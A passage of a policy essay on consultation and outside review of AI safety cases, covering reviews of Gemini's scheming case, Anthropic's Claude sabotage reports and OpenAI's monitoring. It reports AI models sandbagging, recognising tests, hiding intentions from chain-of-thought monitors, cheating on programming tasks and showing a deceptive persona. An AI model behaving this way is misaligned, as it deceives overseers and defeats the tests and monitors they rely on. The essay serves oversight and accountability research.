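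NOPSEMA accepted the plan in March 2022, and Santos began drilling that summer. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan on the Tiwi Islands, asked the Federal Court to overturn the acceptance, arguing that Santos had never consulted his clan. The wells were roughly 140 kilometres from the islands, but he said the clan had spiritual and cultural ties to that part of the sea and relied on its marine life. In September 2022 Justice Mordecai Bromberg agreed that the regulator had not been entitled to accept the plan, and set the acceptance aside.

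Santos stopped drilling and appealed. It argued that the clan's connection to the sea did not count as an "interest" under the regulations, and that a duty to consult everyone with such a connection would be unworkable. Three appeal judges rejected both points that December, in *Santos v Tipakalippa*. They said the company did not have to track down every clan member, because there were established ways to consult a group that holds its interests in common.

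Santos then consulted the islanders and submitted a new plan, which NOPSEMA accepted in December 2023, about fifteen months after the first ruling. By then Simon Munkara, of the Jikilaruwu clan, had brought a second case over the pipeline that would carry the gas past the islands. He argued that new information about underwater cultural heritage obliged Santos to revise its older, separate plan for the pipeline. The court halted part of the work while it heard the case.

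In January 2024 Justice Natalie Charlesworth ruled for Santos. She gave no weight to a map of cultural sites that an expert had prepared for the case, because she found it too unreliable. She also criticised how the expert and a lawyer had dealt with the islanders whose accounts the map was meant to record. The court later ordered the Environmental Defenders Office, the legal charity that had represented the islanders, to pay Santos about A$9 million in costs. Santos finished the pipeline, and gas began to flow from the field in September 2025.

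The islanders' right to consultation therefore delayed Santos's drilling by more than a year but did not stop it. The delay was a real constraint on a company with billions of dollars committed and a drilling rig on hire, though it was less than many of the islanders wanted.

### Does consultation have to be early, and enforceable in court?

The evidence supports a weaker version of a claim researchers often make, that consultation constrains a decision only if it comes early and a court can annul the result.

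Barossa shows that consultation can constrain a project even when it comes late. The law required Santos to consult before the regulator accepted the plan, but by then the company had already committed its money, and by the time of the ruling it was drilling. The court could still impose a delay. Earlier consultation might have led to a different kind of change, such as a new route for the pipeline while it was still being planned. When people are consulted probably affects what they can change more than whether they can change anything.

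A court's power to annul a decision also doesn't guarantee that consultation will change it. Courts had this power throughout the period of the California study, and the statements still barely changed in emphasis. The power isn't necessary either, since developers obtained concessions in the EU Code without suing anyone. They could withhold their signatures, which officials badly wanted.

Tipakalippa and the AI developers had very different resources, but each could cause serious problems for anyone who ignored them. An individual who comments on an impact statement usually can't, and *Seven County* will make it harder still. At present, an AI developer that ignores the public risks only some bad publicity. For public comments to affect a release, commenters would need similar power, for example through a rule that no regulator may approve a safety case until the developer has answered every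 serious objection in writing, with a right to sue if it hasn't.

### Other reasons to consult, and the objections in AI

Consultation may be worthwhile even if it seldom changes the decision, because people have a claim to a say in risks that others impose on them. OpenAI has come close to accepting this for the most extreme case, AI that improves itself without human involvement. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company said that whether to pursue such AI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". It would be odd to hold that view and give the public no chance to comment on the safety case for such a system. But a comment period is a limited form of democracy, and Eckerd and Heidelberg (2019) point out that public participation probably won't happen unless the law requires it, and that officials tend to treat required participation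 as one more hurdle.

Outsiders also know things that developers don't. Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a model's ability to find software flaws is tolerable because organisations will install fixes within two weeks. A hospital technician could point out that updates to some of the hospital's machines take a year because the manufacturer has to approve each one. An AI researcher might never think of this defeater. Ulibarri and colleagues cite evidence that plans made with the people they affect are less likely to overlook important environmental concerns, though much depends on how the organisers run the process.

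Some of the objections are specific to AI. A safety case about biological weapons might describe which steps of an attack the model can help with and which jailbreaks nearly worked, and these details could help an attacker. The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments therefore promised public transparency with two exceptions. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that are commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*). The exception for risk is hard to dispute, but the one for commercial sensitivity is much easier to abuse because the company will usually judge how sensitive its own information is.

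Governments have been secretive as well. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing the cyber risks of frontier models, and asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but does not plan to publish the details. The article compares this unfavourably with the approval of medicines, but accepts that a government would want to keep knowledge about offensive hacking private. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complained in the summer of 2026, when US officials were already restricting some releases, that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Unless the standard is written down, the public can't usefully comment on whether a model meets it.

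Consultation also takes time. A comment period of 45 days, as for an American impact statement, would be 15 days longer than the White House's 30 days. The developer would need more time to read the comments and act on them, and it might be improving the model meanwhile. Each week of delay also costs the company money and keeps a useful product from its customers. It is also hard to say whom the developer should consult. The Australian judges could tell Santos to meet particular clans, but a model with hundreds of millions of users could affect almost anyone.

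These objections apply most strongly to publishing a complete safety case for each model and waiting for replies, and much less to consulting on the objectives and scope. A developer can settle those well before any release and apply them to many models. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a company counts a hundred deaths as severe, or that it has left radiological weapons off its list. These are also the choices the public is best placed to comment on, because they depend on what risks people are willing to accept. A developer could publish them once a year and take comments for 45 days without delaying any release. The public would still be unable to check the test results and would have to rely on reviewers with access to them.

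## What have independent reviews of AI safety cases found and changed?

Outside reviewers have found serious gaps in the safety arguments that Google DeepMind and Anthropic published, and Anthropic has rewritten parts of its reports in response. Most of these reviews came out weeks or months after the model's release, so they could not have affected it. In 2025, outsiders also advised OpenAI before it released gpt-oss and Anthropic before it released Claude Opus 4, when the advice could still have changed what the companies deployed.

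### How Barrett and colleagues reviewed the Gemini case

Barrett and colleagues' review of the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the easiest to follow because *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes their method step by step. Google DeepMind cites published research and its own threat modelling to support the premise that severe harm from scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness. It cites Gemini's poor results on test tasks to support the premise that the model lacks at least one of the two.

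The argument holds if Gemini lacks either dangerous stealth or situational awareness, so the tests would have to miss both for it to fail. Suppose the chance that they missed each ability is 10% (an invented number). The chance that they missed both would be 1% if the errors were independent, but could be as high as 10% if they weren't. They probably aren't independent, because a model with situational awareness could recognise a test and hide its stealth by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind gave no proof that Gemini was not sandbagging.

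The six reviewers first read Google DeepMind's safety case separately and noted their concerns, then tried to establish its scope. The safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company had described severe incidents as ones that "significantly harm humanity" and said society should judge which harms qualify. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees, the company must state what scale of harm it means, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

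"Internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Chrome, Android and Gmail. A model that helps a few researchers plan experiments could harm people in far fewer ways than one that can edit Chrome's code.

Next, the reviewers worked out for themselves how a model inside Google might cause severe harm, because Google DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis. In some of their risk pathways, a model does the damage directly, for instance by disrupting Google's services or attacking critical infrastructure. In others, a model only weakens the company's safeguards, perhaps because staff rely on it too heavily, and a later model exploits the weakness. The reviewers also noted that a model could cause severe harm simply by being unreliable, without any scheming.

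These pathways helped the reviewers judge criticality, which determines how much rigour a safety case needs. They used a method from the car industry that considers how severe the harm would be, how often the system is in a position to cause it, and how well people could control the situation. The harm was severe by definition, exposure could be high if Google used the model across its products, and control was uncertain. They concluded that the case needed the rigour required for a highly critical system and fell well short. That standard is demanding if Google DeepMind meant the case only as research, but it is right for a document that supports a release.

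### The premises and the evidence

Two of the reviewers then took half the argument each, looked for reasons each step might fail, and criticised each other's work. The weakest premise was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph arguing that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

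They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after it released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. This example is weaker than they suggest, because the loss is less than half of the $1 billion they set as the minimum for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash clearly meets that minimum, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

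The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities. They did so by comparing two probabilities:

P(poor results, if the model lacks the ability) / P(poor results, if the model has it)

The closer this ratio is to 1, the less we learn from the tests. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth abilities does badly on the tests 95% of the time, and a model with them does badly half the time, because the tests are unrealistic or the model is sandbagging. The ratio is then 1.9, and someone who started with even odds would, after seeing a model do badly, be only 66% confident that it lacked the abilities.

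Barrett and colleagues thought figures like these were too subjective to publish in their main text, and gave their verdicts in words. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do Google DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. The two reviewers who did this exercise found it a useful discipline but could not directly use the results.

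Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are full arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. In the first, they criticise the use of behavioural tests to show that a dangerous ability is absent. In the second, they criticise the reliance on human oversight, since an AI can work faster and produce more than people can check. In the third, they argue that testing the product is never enough without evidence about the company's processes and organisation, which is standard in aviation and nuclear power. AI developers would find the third hardest to answer, because no test result for a model could provide that evidence.

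Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues report no reply to their criticisms and no change to the safety case. The review appeared ten months after the company published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could influence only later decisions, whether or not Google DeepMind used the case in its release decision.

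The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analyses. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months building substitutes. They praise the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests. They also worry that criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, which is a real danger while publication is voluntary.

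### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic gave METR much more material to review. In its pilot sabotage report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that led to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. METR also saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds.

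METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but keep the intentions, and anyone monitoring its reasoning will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

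Anthropic had probably been wrong about how it had trained its own models, and it might never have checked if METR hadn't asked. The mistake affected one of the report's three main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Its main disagreement was that the model could have misaligned tendencies so habitual that it never needed to reason about them in writing. METR also could not check everything it was told. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

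METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October, about five months after Anthropic released Opus 4. The review came too late to delay that release, but it may have affected later models. METR had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought, and it thought the steps Anthropic proposed for future models were promising.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

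Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. It published a sabotage report on the evening of 10 February, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), and gave METR a version to review the next day. METR published its findings on 12 March, five weeks after the release. Its reviewers had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the five passages that the company redacted from the public report. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of their questions.

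METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was much less convinced by Anthropic's argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and METR rated its view of that claim as "uncertain". Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to be able to recognise as tests.

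METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs while measuring how long a task the model could complete. It caught Opus 4.5 cheating in five, but had not checked the two models in the same way. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic's own assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour METR listed, so there could well be more, although cheating on a programming test is very different from planning a catastrophe.

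METR (2026) acknowledges in its summary that it was more confident in its agreement because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. A reviewer working before the release would not have had this evidence.

Five weeks without a catastrophe is also fairly weak evidence. By the rule of three, it shows only that catastrophes happen less often than about 31 times a year. The absence of lesser incidents and surprising demonstrations is stronger evidence, because some customer would probably have noticed if the model were far more capable than Anthropic thought. But a model that was deliberately waiting to cause harm would look the same as a safe one.

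METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. Anthropic had originally based its main argument about training on the idea that reinforcement learning was the likely source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that such goals could also arise in other phases of training. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the relevant claim.

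In its review of the revised report, METR still recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. This would have strengthened a safeguard, whereas the revisions METR credited changed only the report.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's sharpest criticism concerned another document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. In one section, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

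At first, five of them had given more worrying answers. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to those five, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that employees might feel freer to give a worrying answer in a survey than in a conversation.

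In its March review, METR wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers. For its later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR obtained more detail and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after follow-up, 15 of the 16 respondents had put the chance below 50%. METR missed this in its first review, which is a good argument for repeated reviews.

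More seriously, the survey's most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Anthropic had also told respondents that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and had headed the key table with a phrase about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge respondents towards reassuring answers.

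METR also made an objection that would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction, progress could still speed up enough to create the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic therefore appears to have been right about the risk, but its report did not adequately explain why.

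METR's reviewers began on 6 March and published in May, three months after the release. They say that without the outside evidence they would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of their objections "critical" if Anthropic had not supplied enough. METR uses that label for objections severe enough to make it reject the main conclusion, and did not use it in any of these three reviews. If the same reviewers had done this work in January, before the release, they might well have refused to endorse the argument, though nobody knows how Anthropic would have responded.

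### Which objections Anthropic dealt with

METR sorts its lesser objections into "significant" ones, which cast real doubt on a claim, and "minor" ones. Comparing the early and late versions of each review gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic responded.

| Anthropic report | Objections in the first version | Objections in the last version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | 48% |
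| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 35% |
| Automated research section | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | 22% |

Anthropic seems to have dealt with between a fifth and a half of what METR raised, a respectable share for a company under no obligation to change anything. These figures don't measure safety. METR dropped some objections because Anthropic explained something privately, and a few of the objections left in the pilot review were new. For the research section, METR counted changes that it expected Anthropic to make.

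Most of the remaining objections were ones Anthropic could not answer by rewriting. In October 2025, METR raised a significant objection that Opus 4 might recognise Anthropic's tests. Five months and several models later, this was also METR's main disagreement about Opus 4.6. To answer it, Anthropic would have needed new experiments on how often its models recognise a test and how their behaviour changes when they do. This fits the suspicion that developers fix easy faults first, but it may also be that nobody yet knows how to run the experiments well.

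One of METR's remaining objections would have been easy to fix. In the pilot report, Anthropic said its conclusions depended on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since a rival with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances for sabotage. Anthropic left this condition out of the Opus 4.6 report. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and repeated the request after Anthropic revised the report.

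Reviewers can also miss problems in areas they were not asked to review. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, at that time, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on conversations that passed through its human feedback platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people's access. Anthropic disclosed it in a later risk report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

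Outside review is still not automatic either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, may request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in that report without changing its conclusions.

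### Advice before release: gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A company cannot recall such a model once people have copies, so advice that arrives after the release is much less useful than usual. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's own researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. They gave it web access and tasks related to creating threats for the biology training, and competition-style puzzles for the hacking training.

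Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise this method. METR (2025) and the other reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks and transcripts of tests, and then met the researchers. The results they saw were for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, not gpt-oss. OpenAI limited them mainly to suggesting more tests, or ways to draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities, that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

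METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the six urgent ones. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought the ProtocolQA result could decide whether OpenAI classed a model as "High" capability, one of the thresholds in its safety framework.

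METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was robust. OpenAI found that an older version had overstated the models' performance, and reran all the models on the corrected version. It also added practice material on faulty procedures to the training, to give the model a better chance of showing its abilities. The corrected test made the models look less dangerous, and may have made the release easier to justify. This doesn't count against the review, since accurate evidence can either strengthen or weaken the case for release.

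In an appendix to its model card, OpenAI lists ten recommendations it adopted from outside reviewers and explains why it declined three others. It declined to remove ProtocolQA from the threshold assessment, which had been recommended because the test reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not. OpenAI also declined to rerun every test with a method that makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little gain, and declined a comparison with its closed models. OpenAI did not adopt eight or nine of METR's recommendations, so the three listed refusals cannot account for all of them unless OpenAI merged several into one.

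The one urgent METR recommendation that OpenAI only partly met was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR pressed, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Without them, outsiders cannot work out what test result would have stopped the release.

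Even so, these reviewers had a way to influence the release decision that METR lacked with Anthropic's reports. Their recommendations went to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group as well as to its researchers, and Wallace and colleagues say that the test results contributed to the decision to release. If the improved tests had revealed a much more dangerous model, OpenAI would have known while it could still hold the model back. However, there is no sign that the advice changed the date or conditions of the release.

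### Advice before release: Claude Opus 4

METR's gpt-oss reviewers took no position on whether the model should be released. Apollo Research did take a position on Claude Opus 4. In 2025 it tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and advised Anthropic not to release that snapshot. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card. It kept training the model and released a later version that May.

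It is hard to say how much Apollo's advice mattered. Anthropic might have corrected the model because of the warning, or might have been about to do so anyway. If Apollo had approved the snapshot, Anthropic would probably still have released a later version. The advice constrained Anthropic only if, without it, the released model would have been more dangerous or come out earlier.

METR later followed up on some of this during the pilot review, when Anthropic let it talk to Apollo about Apollo's observations. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots and what the company had done about it, and Anthropic supplied evidence. METR did not list the persona among its remaining objections, which is mildly reassuring about the released model, though people had been using the model for months by then.

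### The reviews compared

| Review | Before or after release | Verdict | Change in the document | Change in the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | After, by about ten months | Important gaps, and weak evidence for the main claims | None reported | None reported |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report | After, by about five months | Agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning | Anthropic corrected its account of pressure on the chain of thought, among other changes | None to Opus 4; Anthropic proposed changes for later models |
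| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | After, by five weeks | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; several claims weak | Revisions resolved two significant and six minor objections | None reported |
| METR on automated research | After, by about three months | Evidence inadequate; accepted the conclusion on outside evidence | METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result | None reported |
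| METR and others on gpt-oss | Before | No verdict on release; METR made 17 recommendations | OpenAI adopted eight or nine of METR's and improved its tests | The tests informed the decision to release; no known change in date or conditions |
| Apollo Research on an early Claude Opus 4 | Before | Advised against release | Anthropic disclosed the advice in the system card | Anthropic released a later version; the effect of the advice is unclear |

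## What must reviewers be allowed to see and publish?

Anthropic found the mistake in its account of Claude's training only because METR could ask the company for details. Barrett and colleagues had far less contact with Google DeepMind and could not establish how widely it used Gemini. A developer usually chooses its own reviewers and agrees with them beforehand what they will examine, which models, records and staff they can consult, how long they have and what they may publish.

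### Why documents are not enough

Reviewers need different things for different jobs, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. To repeat a developer's test, they may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. To judge a whole safety case, they need the developer's risk analysis, its test evidence and its criteria for accepting a risk. The Forum also warns that documents describe the safeguard the engineers intended, which may differ from the one that is running. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on some conversations, and nobody could have learned this from a description of the filters.

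Reviewers need to see training data to find out whether a developer trained its model to do well on a particular test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. A developer might report that its model hardly ever resists when people try to shut it down. If the developer trained the model to do well on that test, the score is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

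### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, the company must get an outside review of a risk report only if two conditions both hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.
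- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that this is so.

The threshold for "highly capable" is so high that a model could do most of Anthropic's research and still not meet it. The company could then redact the crucial parts of its report without having to show them to any outsider.

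The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of a whole risk report or any section of it, which Anthropic must then carry out. It has had this power since version 3.2, adopted in April 2026. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. The review can be private, though, so the public might never read it.

Mowshowitz reported that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and later reporting is consistent with this. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, reports that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. That review covers only one chapter and looks like a separate arrangement, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas a reviewer appointed under the policy may publish anything that isn't confidential.

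When the policy does apply, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may publicly criticise its redactions and its conduct during the review. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative or partner who works there.

The timing is much worse, because the reviewers may start after the executives have decided. Anthropic's chief executive and policy officer approve the risk report and any plans that depend on it, then send the report to the board and the Trust. Anthropic has until a week after that to send it to the reviewers, and asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

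If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between risk reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. But the clause on outside review mentions only risk reports, so as written it does not require Anthropic to show outsiders the analysis most closely tied to a launch.

### One report on four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026), METR reviewed companies instead of models, examining how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing.

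METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

METR has often had less freedom than this. Before METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post (METR, 2026).

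To get four rival companies to take part, METR let any of them leave without public notice at any point before approving the disclosures. A company could have left because it expected damaging findings, and readers can't tell whether one did. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

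METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing all this. Its disclosures also show how weak a reviewer's position is when the company can refuse to take part in the next review.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

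They found several new faults, and OpenAI later said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards. The work took two people three weeks, or about a month and a half of one person's time. Barrett and colleagues spent well over twice as much time on the Gemini case, and their review led to no reported change. The comparison is rough, because a developer can fix a software fault more easily than a weak argument, but it suggests that access to the code can help reviewers more than extra months of work.

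METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have made them properly, but patches sometimes fail, and a developer that relies on its monitoring system in a safety case needs to know that it works. OpenAI could have invited the same two researchers back to check. They had tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during their visit, so a return visit would also have had to cover the new parts.

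OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, relaying a CNBC article, reports that the pilot was not meant to be fully transparent to the public. This is reasonable, since details of the faults could help an attacker. But OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions.

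Hidden redactions make a reassuring report less informative. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company does or doesn't have a serious problem, and that reviewers would find such a problem 60% of the time. After a clean report, the reader should put the chance of a problem at 29%:

0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.29

Now suppose the company can secretly remove half of these findings. The chance of a clean report when there is a problem rises from 40% to 70%, and the reader should put the chance of a problem at 41%:

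0.7 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.41

These numbers are invented. The effect occurs even if the company removes nothing, because readers have to allow for the possibility as long as the contract permits it. If the reviewers can say that the company cut something, readers can at least ask what it was. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that such evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company was keeping its safety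 commitments.

Anthropic went on to give one evaluator most of this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to NDTV, the six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

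Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Only METR was in the highest, and the others had much less access. In the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and don't need approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's work with the consulting firm Accenture was at an early stage, and it was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

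OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's and Altman's pledges, September | On Anthropic's account, how the company operates and whether it keeps its commitments | Continuing, on a former OpenAI employee's account of Altman's pledge | Comparable to an employee's | Details left open |
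| METR at Anthropic, October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff, with some exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
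| METR at OpenAI, November | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; second assessment not yet settled | No end date reported | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Quality and coverage of alignment tests run after training | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents; some researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
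| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | Watching and debugging training by studying the model's internal workings | No end date reported | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

METR can examine Anthropic's practices broadly, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and decide how to search for bad behaviour. It had proposed a broader survey that would have included internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

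A narrow scope has some advantages. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Six people could make real progress on these in four months. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs worries that METR's six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents.

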